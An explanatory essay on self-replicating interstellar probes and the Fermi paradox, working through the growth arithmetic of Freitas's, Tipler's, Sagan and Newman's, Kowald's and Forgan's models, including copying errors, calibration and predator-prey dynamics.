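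1. REPRO accelerates for four years to 12% of light speed, coasts for 43 years and brakes for about four.
2. It lands a 443-tonne seed on a small moon of a giant planet.
3. The seed spends 500 years building a factory.
4. The factory completes one new REPRO every 500 years, fuelled with gas from the giant planet's atmosphere.

The first copy therefore leaves about 1,000 years after its parent arrives, and construction takes about twenty times as long as the flight. Freitas assumed space and manufacturing technology about ten times better than that of his day. Where the Daedalus design had no guidance on materials, he used the mix of elements that American industry consumed in the 1970s. Freitas and Merkle count 84 elements in his inventory.

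If every factory kept working, each 500-year period would produce as many probes as the previous two combined, as in the Fibonacci sequence, apart from a small correction for flight time. In the long run, the number of probes would double about every 740 years.

Copying ten times more slowly than Tipler assumed makes little difference to his argument. If every step covered six light-years, the distance to Barnard's star, and took 1,050 years, the probes would still cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years in about 18 million years, less than 0.2% of its age.

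### The case for refusing to build them

Tipler had already conceded that a civilisation might fear losing control. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* quotes him as saying that such an intelligent machine might "go into business for itself" and treat its makers as competitors. Readers of *Physics Today* soon raised the same worry. According to Science Frontiers, which summarised their letters in 1982, some asked whether an intelligent civilisation would be stupid enough to build such machines, and some thought that radiation in space might alter their programs. One said that man was a self-reproducing, energy-hungry machine with a taste for exploration, and had already invaded the Earth. The biologist Leonard Ornstein worried instead that rebuttals of Tipler would revive the campaign for radio searches.

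Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 with "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". They thought that Tipler, by concluding that we are alone, was once again giving humanity a special place in the universe. They disputed his timetable less. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Tipler wrote that he and Sagan had both calculated that a determined civilisation could explore or colonise the galaxy in less than a billion years.

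Sagan and Newman objected to the machines themselves. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) summarises their objection as a claim that replicating probes are too much like viruses for anyone to build. The case is most persuasive as a comparison of what the builders would gain and what they would risk. They would learn about distant stars, but mostly after thousands of years, and ordinary probes could tell them about the nearest ones. They would risk releasing machines that never stop copying themselves and eventually consume the builders' own planets and everyone else's. A civilisation could decide against building such probes even if it thought a runaway very unlikely. It would also have reason to stop its neighbours from building them, since a neighbour's runaway could destroy it too.

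### Reworking the growth figure

Sagan and Newman supported this with a calculation of unchecked growth, which later sources report differently. Ellery gives a result of about 10^47 probes after 150 generations. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) describes a single probe converting the entire mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within two million years.

The number of probes does not quite fit the number of generations. If the population doubles each time, 150 generations give

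2^150 ≈ 1.4 × 10^45

which is about 70 times too few. Reaching 10^47 takes 156 doublings. A different number of offspring doesn't fix the mismatch. If each machine made two copies and carried on working, the population would triple each generation and pass 10^47 in the ninety-ninth. After 150 generations it would be about 4 × 10^71.

The masses are a bigger problem. The galaxy's stars and gas weigh roughly 100 billion Suns, or 2 × 10^41 kilograms. Divided among 10^47 probes, that leaves two milligrams for each. For a machine of mass m and a galaxy of mass M, the number of doublings needed to convert everything is

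n = log₂(M / m)

This gives 147 generations for a one-gram machine, 118 for Freitas's 443-tonne seed and 104 for his fully fuelled ship. The figure of 150 is therefore about right for a one-gram machine but too high for one that could mine an asteroid. The error matters little to the argument because growth is exponential, so starting with a machine several hundred million times heavier saves only 29 doublings.

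Sagan and Newman's 150 generations in two million years works out at 13,000 years each, far longer than the 100 years Tipler allowed for copying, although Centauri Dreams says they chose a much higher replication rate than he did. The important difference is that Tipler's machines stop replicating once they have made the copies they need, and then turn to exploration. Placing one probe at each of 100 billion stars takes only 37 doublings, whereas converting the galaxy into 443-tonne seeds takes about 80 more.

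Energy and flight speed would also keep the population from doubling all the way to 10^47. The 1980 lunar seed needed 17 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the Sun's entire output could run machines weighing about four Earths, roughly twice the combined mass of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars. A 443-tonne seed would reach that total after 65 doublings, which would take 65,000 years at a thousand years per doubling. Crossing the galaxy would take a few million years, as in Tipler's calculation. The stars would survive, since they are mostly hydrogen and helium and nobody has designed a replicator that could mine one. A runaway could still consume the rocky planets of every system it reached, which would be reason enough for a civilisation to fear it.

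### Everyone would have to refuse

Caution explains the missing probes only if every civilization was cautious. The astronomer David Brin, who reviewed the debate in *The Great Silence* (1983), called this difficulty the principle of non-exclusiveness. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains it as the idea that alien species will not all behave the same way.

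If n civilisations decide independently and each has a chance q of launching, the chance that none does is

(1 − q)^n

Wiley finds that published estimates of the number of civilisations the galaxy has ever produced almost never fall below 10,000. If 10,000 civilisations each had a 1% chance of launching probes, the chance that none did would be about two in 10^44. For even odds that none did, each civilisation's chance of launching could be at most about one in 14,000.

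Wiley also estimates how many replicating probes should be in the solar system now. He multiplies the number of societies, including colonies, by the share that launch probes, the number of missions each sends and the fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches. His lowest figures are 100,000 societies, a tenth of them launching, one mission each and 1% of the galaxy reached, which gives 100 probes. His highest figures give 100 billion. He calls the result absurd and takes it as a measure of how serious the Fermi paradox is. Sagan and Newman would dispute that a tenth of societies launch probes. But even with Wiley's other figures at their lowest, the share would have to be below one in a thousand for the expected number of probes here to drop below one.

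Sagan and Newman's best answer is that civilisations do not decide independently. They all face the same danger, and anyone clever enough to build a replicator may be clever enough to see it. This shared reasoning could produce far more agreement than the formula allows. But the human record is discouraging. As one reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out, nuclear weapons are suicidal for civilised society, and people built tens of thousands of them. Civilisations would also have to maintain their restraint for as long as they survive. If 10,000 civilisations each survived for a million years, with a one-in-a-billion chance of launching in any year, we should expect about ten launches.

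A prudent civilisation might try to stop a reckless one. If it lived 1,000 light-years away, it would learn of a probe's launch 1,000 years later, and its ships, flying at a tenth of light speed, would need another 10,000 years to get there. By then, with Freitas's doubling time, one probe would have become about 30,000. Guards stationed near every star could act sooner, but a civilisation that posted them would itself have spread across the galaxy, and its guards ought to be in our solar system.

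Ellery, in *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, describes Dobler's suggestion that different reasons keep different kinds of civilisation away. If fear stopped nine civilisations in ten, expense stopped nine-tenths of the rest and so on, four such reasons would reduce 10,000 potential launches to one, and six would reduce the expected number to 0.01. This is more believable than one motive that every species shares, but together the reasons must still stop almost every civilisation at all times. Ellery adds that, for practical purposes, the result would be the same as if there were no other civilisations.

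### Whether design can prevent a runaway

Tipler offered three answers to the fear of losing control of the probes. The makers could integrate the controlling program so closely with the rest of the software that a copy without it would not work. They could have the probes set up colonies of the makers' own species, and the colonists would destroy any machine that escaped control. Or the makers might not mind losing control, because a machine of human intelligence would be a person with a metal body and the same right to freedom as they had.

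The last answer shows how much the definition of a runaway depends on whose intentions count, since neighbours might have many reasons to object to machines that their makers were content to free. The answer about colonies is more practical, but the settlers would need enough industry to defeat a replicator that could use the same raw materials.

Wiley takes up the answer about design, and calls Sagan and Newman's position "voluntary refrainment". He compares replicators with human cells and also cites ordinary computer memory. Each bit leaks charge, and the computer has to restore it many times a second, yet very few errors go uncorrected anywhere in the world. This is a good reason to expect far fewer copying errors in probes than in living things. But people make memory chips in specialised factories and replace those that fail, whereas probes would have to make their own from asteroid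 rock for thousands of generations.

Wiley also argues that critics underestimate the probes. He suspects these critics of "biological bias", the belief that a computer cannot match a human mind. Tipler's supporters, he says, imagine an intelligent machine that would notice if one of its offspring were dangerously abnormal, while Sagan and Newman's supporters imagine a primitive probe with replication recklessly added. In his view, if we cannot imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans turning into a cancer that consumes the galaxy, we should not expect it of such probes either.

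The test is less reassuring than he intends, because the distant descendants of wise explorers could conceivably abandon their ancestors' aims. Intelligence might also help a machine get around its own limits, as the 1980 lunar team feared. Wiley dismisses deliberate release by a malevolent civilisation because neither side of the debate has it in mind. But if one civilisation is enough to fill the galaxy with explorers, a malevolent one could fill it with something worse, and better engineering by everyone else would not prevent it.

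### What an intact galaxy rules out

If launching probes were likely to cause runaway replication, one launch anywhere nearby in the past few billion years would probably have used up our planets. To explain why the planets survive, Sagan and Newman would have to assume nearly perfect restraint throughout the galaxy's history. If a runaway were unlikely, civilisations would have less reason to hold back, and harmless probes should be common. Sagan and Newman could still be right, because a civilisation might refuse even a tiny risk of losing everything. But their argument depends on how seriously every civilisation takes the danger, even if the danger is small.

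Our own survival is weak evidence that runaway replicators are rare, since nobody could be living in a system they had consumed. Other galaxies provide better evidence. Centauri Dreams quotes Freeman Dyson's 1964 remark that a "cancer of purposeless technological exploitation" should be observable, and Ellery reports no evidence of large-scale engineering in any galaxy. Runaways on that scale must therefore be rare, although a fleet that consumed only small asteroids would be very hard to see from another galaxy.

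Robert Freitas based his objection on this distinction. In a 1983 paper that Centauri Dreams quotes, he argued that our incomplete observations rule out only civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like, exploitative, highly-observable technology". Millions of quieter ones might exist without our knowing. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) he went further and called the question "Where are they?" a sophism.

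The objection is strong against any claim that the galaxy is empty of machines. One 443-tonne seed in the asteroid belt would be about one part in five million billion of the belt's mass, and searches of the solar system have not been thorough enough to exclude it. Tipler accepted that the evidence was not conclusive, but replied that visitors would probably have come when life on Earth was still single-celled, with no reason to hide, and that their debris should by now fill the asteroid belt. The debris claim assumes a wasteful industry, whereas a probe that made a few copies, recycled its materials and moved on might leave very little.

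Non-exclusiveness creates a problem for Freitas too, because every fleet that came here would have to be inconspicuous. But a fleet limited to a few copies at each star would be inconspicuous even if its builders hadn't tried to hide it. The absence of visible damage is therefore much better evidence against runaway fleets than against controlled ones.

### The premises still in dispute

Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that working probes could cross the galaxy quickly, but whether anyone can build them is less settled. Tipler, Wiley and Ellery treat the engineering as achievable. Jones (2017), in *Practical Von Neumann Machines and the Fermi Paradox*, complains that scholars generally ignore how hard it would be to design, build and operate such machines, and Marinko's objections about ore, furnaces and ageing parts support him.

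The main disagreement is still about whether anyone would launch the probes. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), a later restatement by Tipler, assumes that intelligent life inevitably expands beyond its planet and never stops. Jones sides with Sagan and Newman in Space Daily's *Are Self Replicating Starships Practical*, and suggests that extraterrestrials could come to fear runaway machines as we do. Both positions generalise from a single species, humans. We have explored a great deal and have also held back from some dangerous technologies, so our history supports either guess.

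The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the idea that we are typical. Sagan inferred that other civilisations exist. Ellery argues that, since humans are developing replicators, other technological species would have done so too, so the lack of probes shows that no such species exist. If he is right, we are not typical, at least in having arisen. The reasoning is valid, but we might be unusual in some other way, such as our willingness to build replicators. Centauri Dreams quotes the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, who co-wrote a book with Sagan, as saying that we do not understand the origins of intelligence well enough to estimate how often it appears.

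In Tipler's fastest scenario, the probes copy themselves through 20,000 successive generations as they cross the galaxy. If faults built up from copy to copy, the fleet might break down before it reached the far side, even if its makers had shown no restraint.

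## Kowald's argument that copying errors stop every fleet

Axel Kowald, who studies ageing at Newcastle University, argued in 2015 that every fleet would break down in this way. His paper, *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, came after NASA's Dawn spacecraft visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt. He thought a probe would be most likely to settle on a large asteroid, because large asteroids offer plenty of material without strong gravity or an atmosphere. Dawn found no probe on either. The bright spots on Ceres had looked like a possible sign of one, but were most likely ice and salt.

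In Kowald's explanation, civilisations build and launch probes, but the probes copy themselves a little worse each time until they can no longer copy themselves at all. The explanation does not require any civilisation to refrain from building or launching them.

### Orgel's theory of ageing

The idea comes from biology. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel proposed that cells age because they make mistakes when they build proteins. Ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, contain proteins themselves, so they also build the protein parts of new ribosomes. A faulty ribosome may build ribosomes that make even more mistakes. If this continues, protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

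Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, set out Orgel's rule for how the errors grow. In slightly different symbols, it is

e(n+1) = a + b × e(n)

where e(n) is the share of faulty parts in generation n. The number a is the share of faults that a generation would add even with perfect tools, and b is how many faults in the next generation each existing fault causes.

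An example with invented numbers, not Kowald's own, shows why b matters so much. Suppose a is 0.001 and the first machine is perfect. If b is 0.5, the share of faults rises to 0.1%, then 0.15%, then 0.175%, and settles at a/(1 − b), or 0.2%. This fleet could keep copying itself indefinitely. If b is 1.1, the share of faults passes 10% in the 26th generation and reaches total failure in the 49th. If each flight covers ten light-years, that fleet would end within 500 light-years of home.

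More careful manufacturing helps little while b stays at 1.1. Reducing a from one in a thousand to one in a million only postpones total failure to the 121st generation. Even a value of b just below 1 may not be low enough. With a at one in a thousand and b at 0.99, faults settle at 10%, which could be too many for a working factory.

Models from the 1970s found the same two outcomes for cells, and Kowald accepts that living cells normally stay on the safe side. Evidence for the theory as an explanation of ageing is mixed. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* describes studies from the 1980s that found no rise in errors in ageing human cells or in the livers of old rats and mice. *Proteostasis and ageing dissidence*, a recent review, reports that protein production does become less accurate with age. Zheng and colleagues compared 235 strains of yeast and found no overall link between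 accuracy and lifespan, but a strong one among the longest-lived tenth. Replacing one gene reduced errors by about 8% and lengthened life by about 9%. These results connect accuracy with ageing, but they don't show that b exceeds 1, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may not.

Kowald stresses that a fleet could break down without a single bit changing in its computers, and biology gives this part of his argument firmer support. According to *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis*, ribosomes make about one error in 10,000 steps, while DNA copying makes about one in 100 million. A cell therefore copies its instructions far more accurately than it carries them out. Kowald expects the same weakness in probes, whose machines cut, weigh, solder and weld with limited precision.

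Freitas and Merkle had already quoted a similar warning from the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who called such inherited defects "physical mutation".

### A fleet that gets worse at copying

Kowald's own model uses two equations. The first gives the quality of a probe, S, after n generations:

S(n) = q^n

Here q is the share of its parent's function that each copy keeps. The second gives the time that a probe needs to copy itself:

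T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

S_d is the quality at which copying becomes impossible, and k sets the overall speed. As S falls towards S_d, the copying time grows without limit.

For his example, Kowald assumed that each copy loses 5% of its parent's function, so q is 0.95, and that copying fails once quality falls to 10%. He set k at 425, which makes the first copying time 500 years, similar to Freitas's estimate. Stars are five light-years apart and probes travel at 1% of light speed, so each flight also takes 500 years. The equations then give these results:

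| Distance from home | Generation | Function remaining | Time for that copying | Total time | Total time with no loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 light-years | 1st | 95% | 500 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 light-years | 20th | 36% | 1,600 years | 29,000 years | 20,000 years |
| 200 light-years | 40th | 13% | 15,000 years | 143,000 years | 40,000 years |
| 220 light-years | 44th | 10.5% | 91,000 years | 324,000 years | 44,000 years |

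The 45th copying never finishes, so the fleet never reaches 225 light-years.

Kowald calls this a toy model, because nobody knows enough about self-replicating machines to build a realistic one. The distance the fleet travels depends heavily on his choice of a 5% loss per copy. If each copy lost 1%, the fleet would get about 1,100 light-years from home, and if each lost 0.1%, about 11,500. A fleet crossing the galaxy in 20,000 steps of five light-years could lose no more than about one part in 8,700 per copy.

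If e in Orgel's rule stands for lost function, Kowald's example is the case where a is 0.05 and b is 0.95, and the loss settles at 100%. The same happens for any q below 1, so the model has no safe range. His fleet fails even though its faults do not multiply, because he assumes that nothing restores what a copy has lost. Kowald anticipates this objection and agrees that engineers could in principle build a probe that copies itself forever, as cells do, but he thinks nobody would have a reason to.

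### Why the makers would accept a breakdown

His case rests on two assumptions that he applies to every civilisation: its members have finite lives, and it has finite resources to divide among its projects. From these he argues as follows:

1. Replicating probes would grow out of an existing space industry. A machine that can build telescopes and power stations at another star needs only one more set of plans to build a copy of itself.
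2. The makers want results while they are alive. The longest-lived animals reach 100 to 200 years, and people who never aged might average 1,000 before an accident or disease killed them. A few thousand years is therefore a generous upper limit.
3. Distant stars matter less to them. They pose less of a military threat, they add less to what earlier visits found, and the news from them arrives too late.
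4. The makers therefore want fast copying. Very inaccurate machines copy slowly because their tools work badly, while very accurate ones lose time to inspections, rejected parts and extra equipment. The fastest design lies somewhere between.
5. Accuracy good enough for endless copying would cost time and give the makers nothing they want. They choose a less accurate design, and the fleet eventually breaks down.

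The weak point in Kowald's argument is the assumption that the fastest design will break down. He sketches a curve of copying time against accuracy and puts the shortest time at a level of accuracy where breakdown occurs, but he has no measurements to support that placement. If a little extra precision saved more time in repairs than it added in inspection, the fastest design might never break down.

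By Kowald's numbers, whether perfect copying is worth the extra time per copy depends on how long the makers are willing to wait. His deteriorating fleet takes about 3,100 years to reach a star 15 light-years away. A fleet with perfect copying would arrive at the same time if it needed 530 years per copy instead of 500. Makers who cared only about those 3,100 years would therefore reject perfect copying if it slowed each copy by more than about 6%. But makers who wanted to reach 100 light-years should accept it even if each copy took 900 years, because the deteriorating fleet slows down so much on the way.

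A second difficulty is that a factory has to replace its own tools. In Freitas's design, building the factory takes 500 years, and work on the first new probe starts only after that. Few cutting tools or bearings would last that long, so the factory would go through many generations of tools within one generation of probes. If it lost 5% of its accuracy with each set of tools, it would probably never finish a probe. If it could stay accurate through a thousand years of making and replacing tools, most of Kowald's problem would already be solved.

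### Many civilisations, each in a small sphere

If Kowald is right, the galaxy could contain many advanced civilisations, each surrounded by a small sphere of its own probes. We would see none because the Sun lies outside all these spheres. In other proposals the difficulty of travel keeps civilisations apart, but Kowald's fleets could go further if copying errors did not stop them reproducing.

A sphere 225 light-years in radius holds about 190,000 stars, or roughly one in every 500,000 in the galaxy. If 10,000 civilisations had each filled such a sphere at a random place in the galaxy, the Sun would have about a 2% chance of lying inside at least one. With half a million civilisations, the chance would be about 60%. The explanation is therefore compatible with many civilisations, but not an unlimited number.

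Kowald's explanation improves on Sagan and Newman's in one respect, because it requires every civilisation only to follow its own interests rather than to give up something useful out of caution. But like theirs, it fails if even one civilisation departs from it.

### Calibration

Ellery has replied to Kowald twice. In 2022 he treated the error catastrophe as a build-up of mutations and said that error-correcting codes would prevent it. This does not address Kowald's argument, which is about badly made parts. In 2025 Ellery added that "precision measurement and calibration" could keep manufacturing accurate over the generations. This is a much better answer, but he gives it only one sentence.

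*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an article on a personal blog, explains how a chain of gauges, each needing to be checked against a better one, can end at something that nobody manufactures. Since 2019, all seven base units of measurement have been defined by fixed constants of nature. For example, the speed of light defines the metre, and the frequency of a particular change in caesium atoms defines the second. A probe a thousand light-years from home could measure the same constants as its makers.

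Suppose instead that each probe copied its measuring rod from its parent's, with a random error of one micrometre per metre. After 20,000 generations, the rods would typically be off by about 140 micrometres per metre. If the errors always went the same way, they would add up to two centimetres per metre. But if every probe checked its rod against light, the error would stay at about one micrometre per metre in every generation. In Orgel's rule, b for that measurement would be close to zero, because the parent's error would no longer affect the offspring's.

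A tool also does not have to be more accurate than its products. Machinists have long made flat plates without a flat reference by grinding three plates against one another in pairs until every pair fits. Human industry moved from crude tools to precise ones, so a probe's factory could plausibly do the same at each star.

Calibrating against a constant of nature can show that a shaft is too short, but not that a weld is weak or a metal impure. To find those flaws, the factory would have to test samples, perhaps by loading them until they broke. It would also need to build lasers, clocks and sensors at every stop, which makes full closure harder. In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) lists measurement standards among the things that a replicating probe needs but a living cell does not.

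The instruments could fail too. Von Neumann showed in 1956 that voting can make a computer reliable even if the parts that count the votes are unreliable, as long as each part fails rarely enough. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* reports that in one type of reprogrammable chip, up to 13% of radiation faults could get past a vote among three copies. A probe could compare instruments it had built by different methods, but it might still miss a fault in something they all shared.

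Calibration seems likely to stop the gradual drift in size and alignment that Kowald's examples suggest. Nobody has tested whether it could hold b below 1 for the whole factory, including its materials and electronics.

### Growth, failure and selection

In *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (2022), Stephen Ashworth examined the claim that such machines must fail after a certain number of generations. He concluded that replicating probes are a likely outcome of interstellar exploration and could spread across the galaxy if they started under favourable conditions. Ellery cites him for the principle that a fleet keeps expanding as long as its probes replicate faster than they fail.

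Ashworth's principle is sound, and a fleet can tolerate many failures. If each probe makes two copies and 40% of them fail, each parent still produces 1.2 working offspring on average. However, Kowald's probes fail more often in each generation. Suppose e in the earlier illustration, with b at 1.1, is the share of copies that do not work. A fleet making two copies per probe would grow for 41 generations, start to shrink in the 42nd and be gone by the 49th. Ashworth's principle therefore answers Kowald's argument only if something keeps the failure rate from rising.

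Selection among the copies might keep a fleet going. Kowald gives every probe in a generation the same quality, but real copies would differ, and some might have no new faults. If each probe made two copies and 60% were flawless, the flawless line would multiply by 1.2 each generation. By the 45th, when Kowald's fleet has stopped, it would number about 3,700. The chance that the line dies out early is about 44% if the fleet starts with one probe, but only 9% if it starts with three, the number Tipler proposed to launch.

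In Kowald's model, a probe with more faults takes longer to copy itself, so the most accurate lineages would tend to reach new stars first and take the material there. This would favor the better copies without an inspector having to choose them.

Selection works only below a certain error rate. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that a self-copying system keeps its information if the error rate per unit stays below

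μ_max = ln(s) / ν

where ν is the number of units it copies and s is the advantage of a working version over a faulty one. For a probe with a million parts and a twofold advantage, the limit is about 0.7 inheritable faults per million parts, or less than one per probe. Eigen was describing molecules, so this is only a rough guide. It does show when selection would fail to rescue Kowald's fleet. If every copy is slightly worse than its parent, there are no flawless copies to take over.

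Relying on selection would also mean letting the fleet evolve. Marinko made this point in July 2026, after readers objected that life has replicated for billions of years. He replied that life replicates with enormous error, and that most offspring are lost while selection sorts the rest. Self-replication is easy, he argued, if errors and long delays are acceptable, but a probe has to build particular things to particular tolerances on schedule. If its makers gave up those requirements, they would have started a biosphere and could no longer say what it would become.

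Selection also preserves only traits that help a probe copy itself. It would remove a line of probes with bad bearings, but not one with a broken telescope, or one that could no longer receive an order to stop. A parent probe that tested each copy and scrapped the failures could check those parts as well. If 60% of copies passed, it would have to build about 1.7 probes for each one it launched. The extra construction seems worthwhile to keep the fleet doing its job, provided the testing equipment does not inherit the faults it is meant to find.

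### Would every civilisation make the same choice?

Kowald's two assumptions, finite lives and finite resources, are broad enough to cover every civilisation, as Ellery requires of any explanation for why no aliens have visited us. But his conclusion also requires every civilisation to value speed over lasting accuracy.

Some makers might want probes that last. Ellery expects long-lived civilisations to become machine intelligences, and a mind that can be repaired or copied may be more patient than a biological creature. Other makers might plan for the distant future because their own star is dying. Caution could also lead makers to build lasting probes. Makers who needed twenty good generations could hardly test that many before launch, so they would probably leave a wide margin for error. If that margin took b well below 1, copying would continue endlessly whether they wanted it or not.

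The makers could also avoid the limit by having probes fly further between copies, since the faults in Kowald's model build up with each copying, not with distance. Ellery says that 24 generations are enough to fill the galaxy. In Kowald's model, a 24th-generation probe would still have 29% of its original function and could copy itself in about 2,200 years, so the breakdown would come too late to stop such a fleet. But to cross 100,000 light-years in 24 generations, flights would have to average more than 4,000 light-years, or 40,000 years at a tenth of light speed. Such long flights would replace the problem of copying errors with that of ageing in transit, which Marinko considers just as serious.

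Alex Tolley, a reader of Centauri Dreams, suggested another solution, a factory ship that travels from star to star and builds probes that cannot replicate. Every probe would be a first-generation copy, so errors would not build up from one probe to the next, although the ship itself would still wear out. Marinko liked the idea but pointed out that the ship can build only as many probes as its stock of vitamin parts allows.

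Kowald therefore gives a plausible reason why many fleets would stay small, but it does not apply to every civilisation. It could still matter alongside other reasons if replicating civilisations are rare. Ashworth similarly regards the absence of probes here as only a weak limit on the number of industrial civilisations, and says there could still be one or a very few in the galaxy.

### Whether faults would end a runaway

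Copying faults might end a runaway as well as produce one. Very few faults would disable a limit on replication while leaving the machine able to copy itself, because random physical errors in a deliberately designed machine are unlikely to produce another working design, as Freitas and Merkle argue. If b is above 1, the descendants of a mutant that escapes its makers will still work less and less well.

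On the Moon, copying errors would stop the colony only after it had run short of sunlight. In the earlier example of a lunar colony, that shortage came after about 34 doublings. With Kowald's 5% loss, a machine of the 34th generation could still copy itself. If the first copy took a year, the colony would reach the sunlight limit in at most about 130 years instead of 34, which would give its owners almost a century more to act.

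The controls might also fail before the copying does. If a machine stops responding to orders once it has lost half its function, that happens in the 14th generation in Kowald's example, while copying continues until the 44th. Those 30 extra doublings could turn each unresponsive machine into about a billion.

Makers could use deterioration as a safeguard by withholding calibration instruments and sending replacements only to colonies that had passed inspection. Unlike a generation counter, the resulting decay would not depend on a single part that a mutation could disable. But the fleet would become less reliable as it grew, and selection would favour any line that could stay accurate without the makers' help. Such a line might calibrate its tools against light, or take good parts from neighbours that could still make them.

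## Probes that prey on other probes

A machine that takes parts from its neighbours is preying on them. In a review of astrobiology, Chyba and Hand (2005) asked why probes that copy themselves and evolve should not form a whole food chain. They credited the point about predation to the biologist Steve Palumbi, and complained that accounts of galactic colonisation relied on exponential growth and ignored ecology. They warned that it is easy to imagine such machines with one fixed behaviour and forget that evolving things change to suit their immediate needs.

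Any probe that could prey on other probes would benefit from doing so. A factory that starts from soil has to dig up many times its own mass, whereas another probe is almost entirely refined material and may contain chips that the attacker cannot make. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) suggests that cannibalism would probably be the most energy-efficient way for a probe to replicate. If offspring inherited this behaviour, it would meet the conditions for evolution, and predators would multiply.

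Chyba and Hand claimed only that predators would slow the fleet's growth and spread, which alone doesn't explain why we see no probes. If predation slowed Tipler's fastest fleet a hundredfold, the probes would still cross the galaxy in 400 million years, about 4% of its age. Forgan set out to test a stronger version of the proposal, in which predators thin the fleet until hardly any probes are left to find.

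### Why neither side dies out

Biologists have described predators and prey with the same pair of equations since the 1920s, when Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra arrived at them independently. If R is the number of prey and P the number of predators, the populations change at the rates

dR/dt = b_R × R − d_R × R × P

dP/dt = b_P × R × P − d_P × P

The four terms on the right are:

- b_R × R, the new prey. Each prey probe copies itself at the rate b_R.
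- d_R × R × P, the prey that predators destroy. The two populations are multiplied together because meetings become more frequent as either one grows.
- b_P × R × P, the new predators, which their parents build from captured prey.
- d_P × P, the predators that stop working.

Both populations hold steady when gains equal losses, which happens at

R = d_P / b_P and P = b_R / d_R

The steady number of prey depends only on the predators' rates. If the prey copy themselves faster, they feed more predators, but their own steady number stays the same.

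Forgan first tried the equations on a single star, counting probes in thousands and time in millions of years. He set b_R at 0.6, d_R at 1.333, and b_P and d_P both at 1, so the populations would hold steady at 1,000 prey and 450 predators. He started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators, which is enough predators to make the prey decline. Once there are fewer than 1,000 prey, the predators decline too. When fewer than 450 predators remain, the prey recover, the predators later increase again, and the cycle repeats every 8.6 million years. The prey swing between about 320 and 2,300, and the predators between about 90 and 1,270.

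Ellery gives the period of such a cycle as

T = 2π√(τ_prey × τ_pred)

where the two τs are the characteristic times over which prey and predators grow or decline. In Forgan's example these are 1.67 million and 1 million years, so T is 8.1 million. The match with 8.6 is not exact because the formula holds only for small swings. Ellery concludes that predators would make the number of probes rise and fall without wiping them out, which leaves the Fermi paradox in place.

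This resilience comes partly from the equations, which allow fractions of a probe. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) mentions this issue, which biologists call the attofox problem. The name comes from a rabies model in which foxes dwindled to about a billionth of a billionth of a fox per square kilometre and then recovered, whereas real foxes would have died out. If the last prey probe at a star disappeared, predators that could live on nothing else would soon die out too, and the star would have no probes until more arrived from elsewhere. Survival across the galaxy therefore depends on travel between stars.

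### Forgan's network of stars

Duncan Forgan, then an astronomer at the University of St Andrews, modelled 500 stars in the Galactic Habitable Zone, a ring about 23,000 to 33,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre where conditions seem to suit complex life. He linked them in a minimum spanning tree, which joins every star without loops, using the shortest total length of links. One star began with both prey and predator probes, and the rest began with none.

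He also limited the growth of the prey. Their births became

b_R × R × (1 − R/K)

where K is the carrying capacity, the number of prey that one star's resources can support. Growth slows as R approaches K, which he set at 20,000. The number of prey leaving for a neighbouring star in each million years was

o × v × R / D

where o is an outflow rate, v the speed of the probes and D the distance to the neighbour. Predators travelled by the same rule. Nothing reached a new star until the first probes had had time to make the trip.

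| What Forgan changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every star had the same rates | Both populations swung with a period of 9.2 million years, then settled |
| Outflow a million times lower everywhere | They took 200 to 400 million years to settle, at almost the same totals |
| Prey birth rate varied between stars, from 0.5 to 2 | The totals kept swinging, mainly every 8.8 million years |
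| Carrying capacity varied, from 5,000 to 30,000 | Smaller, irregular swings with no clear period |
| Outflow varied tenfold | Prey and predators fell out of step at single stars, but not across the galaxy |

Large numbers of prey survived in every case. When all the stars share the same rates, the populations balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. The total of 500,000 prey is 95% below the 10 million that the network could support without predators, but that still leaves about a thousand prey at every star, and we have not found one. Forgan calls the predator explanation "weak at best, and in effect not a solution at all".

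The case with very low outflow is a little less certain. For the first few hundred million years, what happens at each star depends heavily on its neighbours and on how many probes they send. People have searched for less than a century, so a search of one system could not show which phase the galaxy was in.

A more serious weakness is that every run in the paper uses the same predator rates, which set the steady number of prey. Forgan told Universe Today that the total stayed high regardless of "how 'hungry' the predators were", but no run in the paper tests this. A predator a thousand times better at turning prey into offspring would reduce the steady number to one prey probe per star, and chance would often remove that last probe. The prey might still persist, because their numbers reach low points at different times around different stars, and a neighbour could restock an empty one. Forgan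 has shown that predators need not wipe out the prey across the galaxy, but his published runs don't rule out that they could.

Forgan's other simplifications probably matter less. The stars in his model don't move, and ore never runs out, though he thinks a typical system has so much debris that exhausting it would take too long to affect the result. Predators never eat one another. If they did, he expects there would be fewer predators and more prey.

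### Predators that can also mine

In Forgan's model, predators without prey die out. Chen and colleagues think this is wrong for probes. A fox can't live on grass, but a predatory probe could probably still mine asteroids, as its ancestors did. A probe becomes a predator when a mutation stops it from recognising other probes as its own kind, so that it treats them as raw material. That mutation is unlikely to remove its ability to use ordinary raw material.

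In Forgan's symbols, their revised equations are

dR/dt = b_R × R − d_R × R × P − B × R

dP/dt = b_P × R × P − d_P × P + A × P + B × R

Predators build copies of themselves from ore at rate A, and prey mutate into predators at rate B. Chen and colleagues assume that B is small and that A is larger than d_P, so predators multiply even without prey.

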